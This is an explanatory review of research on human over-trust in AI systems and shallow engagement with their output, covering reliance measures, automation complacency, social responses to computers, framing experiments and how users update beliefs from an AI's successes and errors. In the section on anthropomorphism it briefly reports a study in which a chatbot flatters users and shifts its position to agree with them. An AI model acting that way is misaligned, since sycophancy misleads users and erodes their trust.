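# How context of use and low task investment shape over-trust in AI systems and shallow engagement with them

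## What do over-trust and shallow engagement mean?

Over-trust in an AI system is the belief that the system is more reliable than it is for the task at hand. Shallow engagement is using a system's output with little thought about its content, whatever the user believes about its reliability. Either can lead a person to accept a wrong answer, and an observer would have trouble telling which one was the cause.

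Research on trust in machines predates chatbots. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) reviewed work on how people use machines such as autopilots and factory controllers. In one case, the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew failed to step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In another, paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Each of those machines did one job, but a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, may reword an email, explain a tax rule and write a program for the same person, and it will probably not be equally good at all of them.

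Two claims try to explain when people accept what such a system gives them:

1. People apply expectations to an AI system according to the context and to past reinforcement.
2. The less people care about a task, the more they rely on the system.

An expectation is a person's estimate of how good an output will be, made before they see or check it. Reinforcement is the effect of earlier outcomes on later behaviour. People repeat what worked and stop doing what didn't. Task investment is how much a person cares about getting a task right, for whatever reason. Experimenters cannot easily make people care, so they usually use money to vary the stakes, which are what a person gains from a right answer and loses from a wrong one.

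Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI and heard accounts similar to both claims. One user examined the system's work at first, decided it was doing a good job, and from then on let it work unchecked. Another would not use an AI output directly for a high-priority task. Twelve people's recollections of their own habits are thin evidence, but the experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) also suggest that stakes matter. Participants sought AI advice less and answered more accurately when the experimenters paid them for accuracy.

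Either claim can be true without the other. Expectations are beliefs that can be mistaken, but caring little about a task doesn't involve a mistake. Someone who knows that a third of a chatbot's film recommendations are bad can still follow all of them, because a bad film wastes only an evening.

### Trust and reliance

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable to a bad one. Reliance is the act of accepting the system's output or acting on it. In their account, beliefs about the system shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on it, and that intention leads to reliance if circumstances allow. Circumstances often prevent this. For example, an operator may trust an automated aid and intend to use it, but then find there is no time to engage it or that setting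 it up takes more effort than it saves.

On this account, over-trust is poor calibration in which trust exceeds what the system can do, and distrust is the opposite error. Lee and See add that trust varies in functional specificity. A person whose trust is highly specific trusts some functions of a machine more than others, while a person whose trust is less specific has one level of trust for the whole machine. Someone with a single level of trust in a general-purpose chatbot can be right about it on average and still over-trust it on arithmetic.

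Reliance without trust is fairly common outside computing. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a customer who does not trust a bank adviser but follows the advice anyway, having concluded that it is still the best option available. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026) describes trust without reliance: a worker believes an AI agent is highly accurate but chooses not to delegate a task to it, because the task is personally meaningful or the stakes are high. This second example also gives slight support to the claim about caring, since the worker's choice depends only on the task while their belief in the system's accuracy stays the same.

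People's attitudes toward relying on AI can differ considerably from their behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' questionnaire ratings of their reliance on an AI correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed its recommendations, so the ratings accounted for about 18 percent of the variation in behaviour. Some of the remainder will be noise in the questionnaire, but probably not most of it. Ma and colleagues watched 20 professionals work through a data-analysis task with an AI agent and found that stated willingness to delegate was only weakly related to how involved people stayed in the work. Their sample is small, and they present the result as a hypothesis for others to test.

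### Right or wrong, accept or reject

An AI system's answer can be right or wrong, and the user can accept or reject it, which gives four cases.

| | User accepts | User rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is right** | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| **AI is wrong** | Overreliance | Appropriate rejection |

Overreliance is therefore a behaviour, whereas over-trust is a belief. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) extends the definition of overreliance to include handing a decision to a system when doing so is undesirable, which the table cannot show. An accountant who is right 95 percent of the time and routinely defers to a system that is right 80 percent of the time is overrelying, even on the days when the system is correct.

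A more awkward gap is that the table does not record what the user would have answered alone. A user who accepts a correct answer may have weighed it and changed their mind, or may have already reached the same answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that 10 of them scored behaviour roughly as the table does, without separating these possibilities.

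### Two measures of reliance

Schemmer and colleagues address the gap by having each participant decide alone, see the AI's advice, and then keep or change the decision. They calculate two ratios from the results.

**Relative AI reliance (RAIR)** is the share of cases in which the user switched to the right answer, counting only cases where the user was wrong at first and the AI was right.

**Relative self-reliance (RSR)** is the share of cases in which the user kept their initial answer, counting only cases where that answer was right and the AI was wrong.

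RAIR and RSR both run from 0 to 1, and a perfect judge of advice would score 1 on each. A user who follows the AI blindly gets a RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0, while a user who ignores it gets the reverse.

In an invented example, an insurance clerk sorts 20 claims into genuine and suspect, first alone and then with AI advice. A colleague sorts the same claims, gives the same initial answers and sees the same advice. The last two columns show how often each ends up with the AI's answer.

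| First answer | AI advice | Claims | Clerk ends with AI's answer | Colleague ends with AI's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Wrong | Right | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Right | Wrong | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Total** | | **20** | **15** | **15** |

The clerk's RAIR is 4 out of 6, or 67 percent, because the AI correctly advised against six of the clerk's wrong answers and the clerk accepted four of the corrections. The clerk's RSR is 3 out of 4, or 75 percent, because the AI wrongly advised against four of the clerk's right answers and the clerk kept three of them. The colleague's RAIR is 2 out of 6, or 33 percent, and the colleague's RSR is 1 out of 4, or 25 percent.

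The clerk and the colleague both accept the AI's answer on 15 of 20 claims, but the clerk gets 15 right and the colleague gets 11. Each would have got 12 right alone, and the AI alone got 14. The clerk does better than both the AI and their own unaided work, which meets Schemmer and colleagues' standard for appropriate reliance over a whole set of decisions. The colleague would have done better without the AI. A 75 percent acceptance rate can therefore occur with either result.

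A simpler figure, the override rate, is the share of wrong AI answers that users reject after seeing them. The clerk rejects 3 of the 6 wrong answers, an override rate of 50 percent against an RSR of 75 percent. The two figures differ because RSR leaves out the two claims where the clerk and the AI made the same mistake. It excludes them because the AI did not cause the clerk's mistakes.

In their experiment, Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Some participants saw only the AI's prediction, while others also saw an explanation that highlighted the words that had influenced it. RAIR was 29.59 percent without the highlighting and 38.87 percent with it, a difference on the edge of statistical significance. RSR and trust barely differed, with trust at 4.45 and 4.40 on a seven-point scale. People followed good advice more often without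 reporting more trust in the adviser, so a study that collected only trust ratings would have missed the change.

Haduong and Smith (2024), in *Raising the Stakes*, use the same pair of ratios to study financial pressure, and Raees and Papangelis count ten studies that report RAIR. However, these measures require a first answer, which a person who opens a chatbot to avoid thinking about a question does not have. Making participants answer first makes them do some of the thinking that shallow engagement leaves out, so these experiments probably understate shallow engagement. Ibrahim and colleagues add that a chatbot's reply can be long, partly correct or a matter of opinion, and then neither "accept" nor "right" has a clear meaning.

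### Complacency, automation bias, offloading and surrender

Four neighbouring terms turn up constantly in this literature, and writers do not always keep them apart.

Automation complacency is too little monitoring of a system that usually works. According to the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), it arises when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. It occurs in both experts and beginners, and simple practice does not eliminate it.

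Automation bias refers to the mistakes people make when they use an automated system to help them decide. They make an error of commission when they follow a wrong recommendation, and an error of omission when they fail to act because the system raised no alarm. The same review treats automation bias as overlapping with complacency, which concerns how people monitor the system, and gives attention a central role in both.

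Cognitive offloading is the broader and mostly harmless practice of using the body or surroundings to reduce mental effort. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) gives the examples of tilting one's head to read sideways print and saving passwords on a computer. A student who uses a calculator offloads the arithmetic but still works out how to solve the problem.

Cognitive surrender is a newer term from Shaw and Nave's *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026). They describe a person who offloads as still reasoning and using what the tool supplies, while a person who surrenders glances at the problem and adopts the AI's answer as their own without checking it. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) makes the same distinction for students, who give up a subtask when they offload and the reasoning when they surrender.

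Surrender is close to shallow engagement. Shaw and Nave avoid calling it irrational, since deferring to a system that really is better can be the best policy. They define surrender by what goes on in someone's head, but experiments mostly record answers. They propose to recognise it by low override rates, short justifications and high confidence even in wrong answers. However, a person who had thought hard and concluded that the system was usually right could also show at least the low override rate.

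### Why acceptance is ambiguous

Two office workers each ask a chatbot to summarise a report. Both summaries contain the same wrong figure, and both workers send them on unread. One believes that chatbots do not get figures wrong. The other suspects that this one may have, but doesn't mind because nobody is going to read the summary. Logs of their behaviour would be identical, but the first worker over-trusts the system, while the second has an accurate view of it and little investment in the task.

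The difference appears when something changes. Tell both workers how often the chatbot misreports figures, and the first has a reason to start checking while the second has learned nothing new. Tell them instead that the summary is going to the board, and the second has a reason to check. The first may still see none. (This assumes that people weigh the effort of checking against the likely cost of a mistake, which is a model with its own evidence and problems.)

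Real users mix over-trust and shallow engagement. One person interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues knew they were not evaluating the AI's work and called this "more of a discipline problem" than a lack of awareness. Another said that when really busy they might not even notice. A third started paying attention only after an AI cited an article that did not exist. The first person's account is hard to reconcile with Ibrahim and colleagues, who describe overreliance as typically unintentional and the product of misaligned trust or expectations. Their description fits a worker who believes an AI's wrong figures, but not one who accepts them without caring whether they are right, although both count as overrelying.

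Trust may not be involved in the shrugging worker's case. Lee and See hold that trust is not a consideration when a person does not depend on the system for anything related to their goals. On that view, if getting the figures right is not one of the worker's goals, trust does not apply. One could argue that the worker's goal is to be rid of the task, and that the worker trusts the chatbot to produce something that will pass. Either way, the worker's answer to "do you trust the AI?" will be hard to interpret.

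Users can also end up with a wrong answer because they lack expertise or check badly, rather than through indifference or over-trust. Raees and Papangelis note that people who have to rely on a system they do not highly trust may lack the expertise to do anything except accept its output. Dissanayake and colleagues followed their interviews with an experiment in which 36 people did programming tasks with an AI coding agent, which sometimes introduced a defect that produced no visible failure. Participants often missed these defects while feeling highly confident. Many had run checks that were too generic to expose the defect, and some found evidence of it but misread it.

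The final answer alone is not enough to separate these cases. A researcher also needs at least to ask users, before the system answers, how accurate they expect it to be, to vary the consequences they face for a mistake independently of that expectation, and to record whether they tried to check the answer.

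## How does the setting shape what people expect of an AI system?

Someone who asks a chatbot to suggest a restaurant and then asks it about a drug dose may expect less of the second answer, although the software is the same. Researchers usually describe such differences in terms from Hoff and Bashir (2015), who reviewed 127 experiments on trust in automation from 2002 to 2013 and sorted the influences on trust into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust machines, which varies with age, culture and personality. Situational trust depends on the circumstances of use. Learned trust comes from what the person knows about a system, by reputation or from having used it.

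The situational layer includes:

- the type of system and how complex it is
- the task and how difficult it is
- the user's workload
- the risks and benefits that the user perceives
- the way someone has framed the task
- the user's own state at the time, such as mood, confidence and attention

A radiologist who uses the same scan-reading software on a quiet morning and during an overloaded night shift has the same disposition and experience both times. If the radiologist's trust in the software differs between the two shifts, the cause is probably situational. Pearson et al. (2016) designed an experiment to test how two situational factors, workload and perceived risk, affect trust in a human or automated source of information.

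The layers of trust are not fully separate. A description that a person reads just before using a chatbot seems to be part of the setting, but Hoff and Bashir count a system's reputation as learned trust. Many experiments on language models vary this kind of description, so they fall on the border between setting and learned trust. What people learn from a system's successes and failures is a separate matter.

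Users of chatbots may depend on the setting more than the operators of older machines did, because they have little other basis for their expectations. Degachi, Kernan Freire and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Mental Models of Generative Conversational Search and The Effect of Interface*, watched 16 regular users search for information with four chatbots. Most understood the system too abstractly to explain why it gave a particular answer. Some held contradictory ideas, for example that it drew on an unstructured mass of text and also on structured databases. Most of the participants had a master's degree, and they rated their technical knowledge highly, so the general public probably understands chatbots no better.

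### Social rules applied to machines

In *Machines and Mindlessness* (2000), Nass and Moon argued that people apply social rules to computers without reflection when the right cues are present. In their view, when a machine uses words, responds to what the user just did and fills a role that a person would normally fill, the user falls back on habits learned from dealing with people, even without believing that the machine is a person.

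Their evidence came from several sets of experiments. People applied gender stereotypes to computers and returned favours to them. They also thought the content on a television set was better when the set was described as a specialist rather than a generalist. This last result is the most relevant to expectations, because people seem to have formed their opinion of the content from the label before thinking about it.

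Nass, Moon and Carney (1999), in *Are People Polite to Computers?*, studied how people evaluate a computer after working with it. According to Aharoni and Fridlund's (2007) summary, people evaluated a computer tutor more kindly in its presence than away from it, much as they might with a human teacher.

The main objection is that the effect may have been limited to the period when it was first studied. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the original study and found that people no longer treated a desktop computer as if it were human. Heyselaar suggests that the theory, called "Computers Are Social Actors" (CASA), may hold only for emerging technology. A looser replication with robots by Leichtmann and Nitsch (2020) also failed to find the politeness effect. However, *Generational differences in the strength of the CASA effect* found that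 the social response varied with age. Adults aged 18 to 29 no longer showed it, while older adults, particularly those aged 43 to 51, still did.

If familiarity gradually removes the response, this may be starting to happen with chatbots. *Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions* repeated most of a 2019 experiment on chatbots that write in a conversational, human-sounding style. The style still increased social presence, the sense of being in contact with someone, but the effects were generally smaller than in the original experiment.

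Researchers also disagree about whether the response is unreflective. Nass and Moon rejected the explanation that people consciously think of computers as human, and *Anthropomorphism of computers* (2012) supports them. In that experiment, a human-like agent and interactive features on a health website led people to evaluate the site in human terms without deliberately thinking of it as human, and this affected how credible they found its information. However, someone who thanks a chatbot may be joking or keeping up a habit they want to keep, which is hard to rule out in experiments that record only behaviour.

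Social responses to an AI system matter for over-trust if they make people expect more accurate answers, but recent work only partly supports this link. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026) analysed more than 2,000 interactions by 115 people and concluded that trust came less from warmth than from the impression that the system's claims were coherent and stable. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025), compliments from a chatbot increased social presence. But when a chatbot complimented users and also shifted its position to agree with them, it seemed less authentic and users trusted it less. People may well be applying a social rule to chatbots here, which is to be wary of flatterers.

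### One chatbot, three descriptions

*Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness* (Pataranutaporn, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known experiment on how describing a chatbot affects users' trust in it. The 310 participants were asked to talk to a mental-health chatbot for up to half an hour and decide whether they would recommend it to a friend.

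Scientific American's *The Assumptions You Bring into Conversation with an AI Bot Influence What* describes how each person first read one of three randomly chosen statements about the chatbot's motives. One group read that the chatbot was an ordinary text-completion program with no motives, and another read that it had training in empathy. A third read a warning that it was manipulative and would be nice only to sell a service.

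In each group, about half the people talked to a chatbot built on GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. The others talked to a version of ELIZA, a program from the 1960s that follows fixed rules. The statement did not affect which system a person got.

People were more likely to believe some statements about the chatbot than others. MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?* reports that 88 percent of those who read that the chatbot was caring believed the statement, compared with 79 percent of those who read that it had no motives and 44 percent of those who read that it was manipulative. After the conversation, everyone rated the chatbot on scales from 1 to 7.

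| System and average rating | Told "caring" | Told "no motives" | Told "manipulative" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3: trustworthy | 5.13 | 4.59 | 3.81 |
| GPT-3: empathetic | 5.24 | 4.15 | 3.88 |
| GPT-3: effective at giving mental-health advice | 4.52 | 3.65 | 3.58 |
| ELIZA: trustworthy | 1.83 | 1.88 | 2.02 |
| ELIZA: empathetic | 1.96 | 1.49 | 1.62 |
| ELIZA: effective at giving mental-health advice | 1.26 | 1.24 | 1.09 |

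With GPT-3, all three ratings differed between the groups by more than chance would readily explain. The warning lowered trust but barely affected the rating of the advice, which was almost the same in the "manipulative" and "no motives" groups. Ratings of general helpfulness did not differ reliably.

With ELIZA, none of the ratings in the table differed reliably. People strongly agreed that ELIZA was repetitive and often made no sense, and describing it as caring did not change their minds. The warning could hardly have lowered the ratings, which were already close to the bottom of the scale. A description seems to influence users only when the system is good enough to leave them in some doubt.

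Pataranutaporn and colleagues also measured the emotional tone of each message with two automatic tools. When people saw the GPT-3 chatbot as manipulative, both their messages and its replies became more negative over the conversation, according to both tools. When people saw it as caring, its replies became slightly more positive according to one tool, and the trend fell just short of significance on the other. These people's own messages showed no reliable trend on either tool.

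MIT News and Scientific American both describe a feedback loop in which a user's attitude, positive or negative, changes the AI's replies, which then strengthen that attitude. These numbers support the negative loop reasonably well but give much less support to the positive one, because the users who were supposedly driving it did not become more positive.

Another problem with the loop is that the tone analysis sorts people by the motive they ascribed to the chatbot, which they reported after talking to it. A bad conversation may have led someone to conclude that the chatbot was manipulative. The ratings in the table don't have this weakness, because they compare randomly assigned groups.

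Nobody in the experiment had to act on the chatbot's advice, so the results are evidence about stated trust. They provide little evidence about whether someone who expects a caring chatbot will follow a bad suggestion.

### Later experiments on beliefs and behaviour

The GPT-3 result is old for this field. The model predates ChatGPT, and most experiment participants now have their own opinions about chatbots. Later work has confirmed that descriptions still change the beliefs people report, but the effects on behaviour are less consistent.

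Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, gave each of 162 people one of six models from the GPT and Claude families. A web page introduced the model accurately to a third of the participants, but described a better model to another third and a worse one to the rest. Everyone then used the model to reproduce a target image, write a message applying for a sales job, and invent funny phrases to fit a set of initials.

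Before the tasks, people who had read an inflated description of the model rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, compared with 4.79 for those who had read a deflated one. The gap narrowed after people used the model, but it did not close. Changes in people's impressions were closely related to whether the model had met their expectations and how capable they felt when working with it, but not reliably related to the quality of the work they produced.

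(The paper's account of its procedure appears to place the first questionnaire before the web page, and in that case the page could not have caused the initial gap. Morabito and colleagues analyse the data as if the page came first. A gap that size is unlikely to be luck, so this is probably loose wording.)

The descriptions also changed how people worked, at least on the task with the initials. People with an inflated description sent more and shorter messages, and what they submitted was closer to the model's own wording, with a similarity score of 0.32 against 0.17. People with a deflated description wrote longer messages, took more time between them and contributed more of their own ideas. Morabito and colleagues read the many short messages as repeated requests for something the model was failing to deliver. On that reading, the people sending them were not content with whatever the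 model produced, so the pattern may not show that high expectations go with shallow engagement.

The description made no reliable difference to the quality of the results, though better models produced better work. GPT-5 scored the results, and it agreed only weakly with human raters, but the human raters agreed with each other no better. Its scores did differ between good and bad models, so a large effect of the description would probably have shown up too.

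*AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026) found a similar split in a much simpler setting. The experiment used Fitts' law, which uses a target's size and distance to predict how long a person takes to hit it. Labelling a familiar kind of system "AI" led people to expect better performance, but it did not change how well they performed, how hard they found the work or how usable they thought the system was. However, moving a pointer leaves little scope for over-reliance, so the result is mainly a reason not to treat higher expectations as evidence of better performance.

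Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested reliance directly in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, using three short videos that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. In their first experiment, with 470 people, those who saw the companion video attributed more thoughts and feelings to the models than other participants did, but did not report more trust. Average trust in the models' output was 4.31 out of 7 after the companion video and 4.77 after the tool video.

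In the second experiment, 604 people answered eight hard factual questions with the help of prepared answers from a fictitious system. Half of the answers were wrong, and half contradicted themselves. People gave the same answer as the system in 76.6 percent of cases after the companion video and 74.4 percent after the tool video, with the other groups in between. Chance could easily produce differences that small. If anything, the groups ranked in the reverse order of their stated trust.

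Behaviour did differ in one case. When the system contradicted itself, people who had watched the machine video followed it 57 percent of the time, compared with an average of 62 percent for all participants. Thinking of the system as a machine may have made them more alert to its faults, but they followed consistent answers about as readily as everyone else.

*Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) found that participants relied less on an AI's writing suggestions after seeing an overview of the values it supposedly held. Some of them saw these values next to their own. The experiment built on earlier research in which Indian and American participants relied heavily on a model's writing suggestions.

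These results are compatible if people act on a description of an AI when it helps them judge whether the output will suit their purpose. A writer who learns that an AI has different values has reason to think its sentences will be wrong for the essay, but hearing that language models are companions doesn't help someone judge an answer about how long food takes to reach the stomach. This explanation is a guess, and it fits the values experiment better than the machine video, which also gave people no new information about the accuracy of a particular answer.

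### Subjective tasks and grave ones

The task changes what people expect. Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019), in *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion*, found that people trusted and used algorithms less for tasks that seemed subjective, such as dating advice, than for ones that seemed objective, such as financial advice. The researchers attributed this to a belief that algorithms lack the abilities subjective tasks need. People became more willing to use an algorithm when the experimenters presented the same task as more objective, or the algorithm as more human-like in understanding emotion.

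Filiz and colleagues (2023) found that the more serious the possible consequences of a decision, the more often people turned down an algorithm, even though it was more likely to be right. The participants may have expected the algorithm to be worse at serious decisions, or they may have wanted a human to answer for a mistake. Only the first of these is a change in expectation, and neither is the same as checking an output more carefully, so the finding doesn't clearly support the claim that people rely less on AI when they care more.

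Both findings concern algorithms in general, and language models may have changed which tasks people trust them with. Many people now bring subjective and personal matters to a chatbot. *Digital Companionship* (Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which around a fifth of ChatGPT users treated it as a social and emotional companion. The other four-fifths may still think as Castelo and colleagues' participants did in 2019, so this doesn't refute their findings. But it suggests that people are now less likely to assume algorithms can't handle feelings, which Castelo and colleagues' own results would predict for a system that sounds human.

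The experiment by Morabito and colleagues suggests that the effect of a model's description may depend on the task. What people had read about the model affected their behaviour most on the initials task, which had no correct answer and depended on the user's taste. It mattered less for the job message and had no consistent effect on the image task, which had a fixed target. A user who can compare an output with a target has less need to rely on a prior opinion of the model. However, everyone did the tasks in the same order, with the initials last, so the effect could also have grown over the session.

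### Search results, assistants and companions

A system's form also affects what users take it to be. In *Tool, Assistant, or Advisor?*, Liu, Ma and Yao (2026) asked 345 people on an online MBA programme to imagine buying noise-cancelling headphones. They all saw the same products, presented as either ordinary search results, an AI-written summary or a conversation with a chatbot. They then chose words to describe the system's role, and the researchers used these choices to sort the participants into three groups.

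The form of a system affects the role people see in it but doesn't determine it. Among people who saw ordinary search results, 48 percent regarded the system mainly as a tool and 17 percent as an advisor. Among those who saw the chatbot conversation, 31 percent regarded it as an advisor, 48 percent as an assistant, and about a fifth still mainly as a tool.

People who saw the system as a tool were more inclined to buy when they found it useful and felt in control of it. Among those who saw it as an advisor, neither usefulness nor control predicted the intention to buy. Liu, Ma and Yao suspect that trust and credibility matter more for the advisor group, which would make it the most exposed to over-trust. They measured neither, though, and the advisor group was the smallest, so the study was less likely to detect an effect there. The participants also looked at still images and spent no money.

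An experiment on advice-taking gives firmer evidence that form affects reliance. In-Mind's *How humans form beliefs about conversational AI* describes a study by Rebholz, Koop and Hütter (2024) in which people received ChatGPT's advice on numerical estimates. Some saw only a number, while others also saw a written explanation or could ask for one. People gave the advice more weight when they had an explanation or could ask for one, although they discounted it when an explanation suggested that the advice was poor. The conversational feature changed how people used an answer as well as how they described the system.

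Companion products seem to attract a different kind of trust. Manoli and colleagues surveyed 101 frequent users of ChatGPT and 101 frequent users of Replika, a chatbot sold as a companion. They measured trust in the chatbot's performance (for example, willingness to take its advice about school and work) separately from trust in the relationship (for example, willingness to admit one's worst mistakes to it).

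| Average trust | ChatGPT users | Replika users |
|---|---|---|
| In its performance | 4.49 | 4.56 |
| In the relationship | 4.03 | 5.74 |

Replika users were much more willing than ChatGPT users to confide in their chatbot, but no more willing to trust its competence. The uses also overlapped, since both groups ranked "advisor" fairly high among the roles they gave their chatbot. Participants chose their own product and used it for more than three hours a week, so the survey can't separate the product's effects from differences between the people who choose it. A single question about trust could still be misleading, because a Replika user who says they trust the chatbot may mean that it won't hold a grudge, rather than that it is competent.

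Where people use a chatbot may also matter. In *Explaining the use of AI chatbots as context alignment*, Scherr, Cao and colleagues (2025) borrow an idea from advertising research, that a message works better if it fits the surroundings in which people receive it. They argue that this might carry over to chatbots because the surroundings take up some of the user's attention, put the user in a frame of mind for work or for fun, and affect the user's mood, which may or may not suit the task.

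In one survey, 5,096 chatbot users in mainland China, Germany, Hong Kong, Japan and the United States reported on their use at home, at work, at school, in public places and while commuting. They also said what they thought chatbots let them do. Their answers yielded seven general possibilities, such as anonymity and easy access, and five kinds of help, including writing, coding and emotional support. These perceptions consistently predicted how much people used chatbots in particular places across the five regions.

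The survey, which is far larger than any of the experiments, supports the idea that people match chatbots to occasions. However, it measured use, and people may use a chatbot heavily in one setting without expecting much of it there. A commuter may use one on every train journey because it is easy to reach and little depends on the answers.

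## How do past successes and failures change those expectations?

Someone who has used a chatbot for a month relies less on how other people describe it, because they have their own experience of when it helped and when it failed. Hoff and Bashir call trust formed this way "learned trust."

A system's record can affect people's behaviour by changing their beliefs, since each success raises their estimate of its reliability and each failure lowers it. The record can also weaken the habit of checking answers. Checking takes effort and brings no reward when it finds nothing wrong, so people who seldom find a mistake tend to stop checking.

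Beliefs and habits usually change together, but they can come apart. A warehouse clerk may know that a stock program miscounts one shelf in fifty and still stop recounting shelves, because 49 recounts in 50 achieved nothing. The clerk's belief is still accurate, and only the habit of checking has gone. (Whether the clerk is being sensible depends on what a miscount costs.)

### Errors that nobody notices

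People learn only from the errors they notice. Suppose that a chatbot gets 20 of every 100 answers wrong and the user notices a quarter of those errors. The user has seen five mistakes in 100 answers, so the chatbot looks 95 percent reliable although it is right only 80 percent of the time. In general:

apparent reliability = 1 − (error rate × share of errors noticed)

A user who thinks the chatbot is 95 percent reliable has less reason to check it. If they then notice only two of the 20 errors in 100 answers, the chatbot seems to have improved to 98 percent. The table compares this chatbot with a much better one.

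| Share of errors the user notices | How a chatbot that is 80% reliable looks | How a chatbot that is 95% reliable looks |
|---|---|---|
| All | 80% | 95% |
| A quarter | 95% | 98.75% |
| A tenth | 98% | 99.5% |
| None | 100% | 100% |

The worse chatbot makes four times as many errors as the better one, but a user who notices a quarter of each chatbot's errors sees a difference of less than four percentage points in their error rates.

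The mistake is counting unexamined answers as correct. A user who thoroughly examined a random 25 of the 100 answers and found five wrong could correctly estimate that 20 percent of all the answers were wrong. But someone who skims all 100 and catches only the glaring errors has no such sample. Outside evidence can also break the spiral, for example when a customer complains about a wrong figure weeks later.

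### Carrying a belief into a new task

A general-purpose chatbot's record on one task may be a poor guide to its performance on the next. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, tested whether people reset their expectations when the same system moves to a new task.

The study's 240 participants, all U.S. adults, worked with a simulated assistant on three tasks: finding grammatical errors, planning a day's travel and answering questions about pictures. The researchers scripted the assistant to be right 30 percent of the time on grammar, 60 percent on travel and 90 percent on pictures. Participants did the tasks in random order, with ten questions in each, for a total of 7,200 decisions.

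Before each task, participants estimated from 0 to 100 how likely the assistant was to answer correctly, and rated their confidence in themselves. For every question, they chose to answer it themselves or let the assistant answer. They then saw the correct answer, the assistant's answer and their own if they had given one, and revised their estimates. The researchers had preregistered five predictions.

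| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| People carry beliefs about accuracy into the next task | A belief 10 points higher at the end of one task went with an expectation 3.0 points higher in the next (4.3 in a simpler model) |
| People update in the right direction, but too little | They moved 0.52 times as far as Bayes' rule prescribes |
| People who believe the assistant is more accurate delegate more | 10 extra points of belief multiplied the odds of delegating by about 1.2 |
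| People who are more confident in themselves delegate less | 10 extra points of confidence cut the odds by about 14 percent, with belief held constant |
| People who generally trust automation expect more at the start | One extra point on a five-point trust scale went with an expectation 8.4 points higher |

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for how far new evidence should move a belief. One way to apply it is to treat the belief as a record of imagined past answers. A person might think the assistant is 70 percent reliable, and hold that view about as firmly as if they had seen it get seven answers right and three wrong. One more wrong answer should then lower their estimate to seven out of 11, or 64 percent. If they moved half as far, their estimate would be 67 percent.

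Slow updating matters most when a first impression is badly wrong. If the assistant gets only three of ten grammar answers right, the same person should lower their estimate of its accuracy to 50 percent. If they update at half that speed, they would still estimate about 60 percent, twice the assistant's real accuracy, and would carry some of that belief into the next task.

Biswas and colleagues treat a complete reset between tasks as the rational benchmark, which seems too strict. The participants knew they were dealing with one assistant, and a system that is good at one task is often good at others. Carrying over three points in ten may be a fair guess without other evidence.

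The same correlation could also arise because people who are optimistic about AI give high numbers before and after every task, whatever happens in between. The main analysis allows for stable differences between people but may not remove them entirely. The random order of the tasks provides better evidence. The assistant's actual accuracy on the previous task also predicted what people expected next, but only when the analysis left out their stated beliefs. The experience therefore seems to have carried over by changing what people believed.

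This result is only partial evidence against the view that people judge each context afresh, because most of the belief did not carry over and people also adjusted for the task. Relative to their expectations at the end of the previous task, they raised them by about seven points more for travel than for grammar, and by nine points more for pictures than for grammar. How much of a belief carries over probably depends on how similar the tasks seem. *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2025) describes work by Vafa and colleagues in which people used a language model's ability in mathematics to judge its ability in physics, but not in literature.

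Participants in the three-task experiment saw the right answer every time, so no errors went unnoticed. Someone who asks a chatbot to plan a real trip may never find out that a better route existed, so their beliefs would probably become less accurate than the participants' did.

### Mistakes a person would not make

People also read more into some errors than others. Dreyfuss and Raux argue that users judge an AI system by how hard a task would be for a person, a tendency they call human projection. In their model, a user thinks of the system as having a single level of ability in a subject such as mathematics. Success on a hard problem is then strong evidence of high ability, and failure on an easy one is strong evidence of low ability. This reasoning works for people, since a pupil who can't add probably can't solve equations either. It fails for AI when the user has the wrong idea of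 which problems are hard:

perceived difficulty for the AI = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × real difficulty for the AI

Here λ (lambda) is the degree of projection. At 0, the user correctly judges how difficult tasks are for the AI, and at 1, the user assumes they are as difficult for the AI as for a person.

To test the model, Dreyfuss and Raux gave 414 multiple-choice questions from international school mathematics tests to adults and to a 2023 version of ChatGPT. ChatGPT got 82 percent right and the adults 67 percent. ChatGPT failed about as often on questions that people found easy as on those they found hard, so how hard people found a question did not help predict whether ChatGPT would get it wrong.

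Then 911 people predicted ChatGPT's performance, while another 222 predicted that of a randomly chosen person. As the questions became harder for people, expectations of ChatGPT fell about half as steeply as expectations of a person. Expectations of ChatGPT should hardly have fallen at all. After seeing one result on another question, participants lowered their estimates more after a failure on an easy question and raised them more after a success on a hard one.

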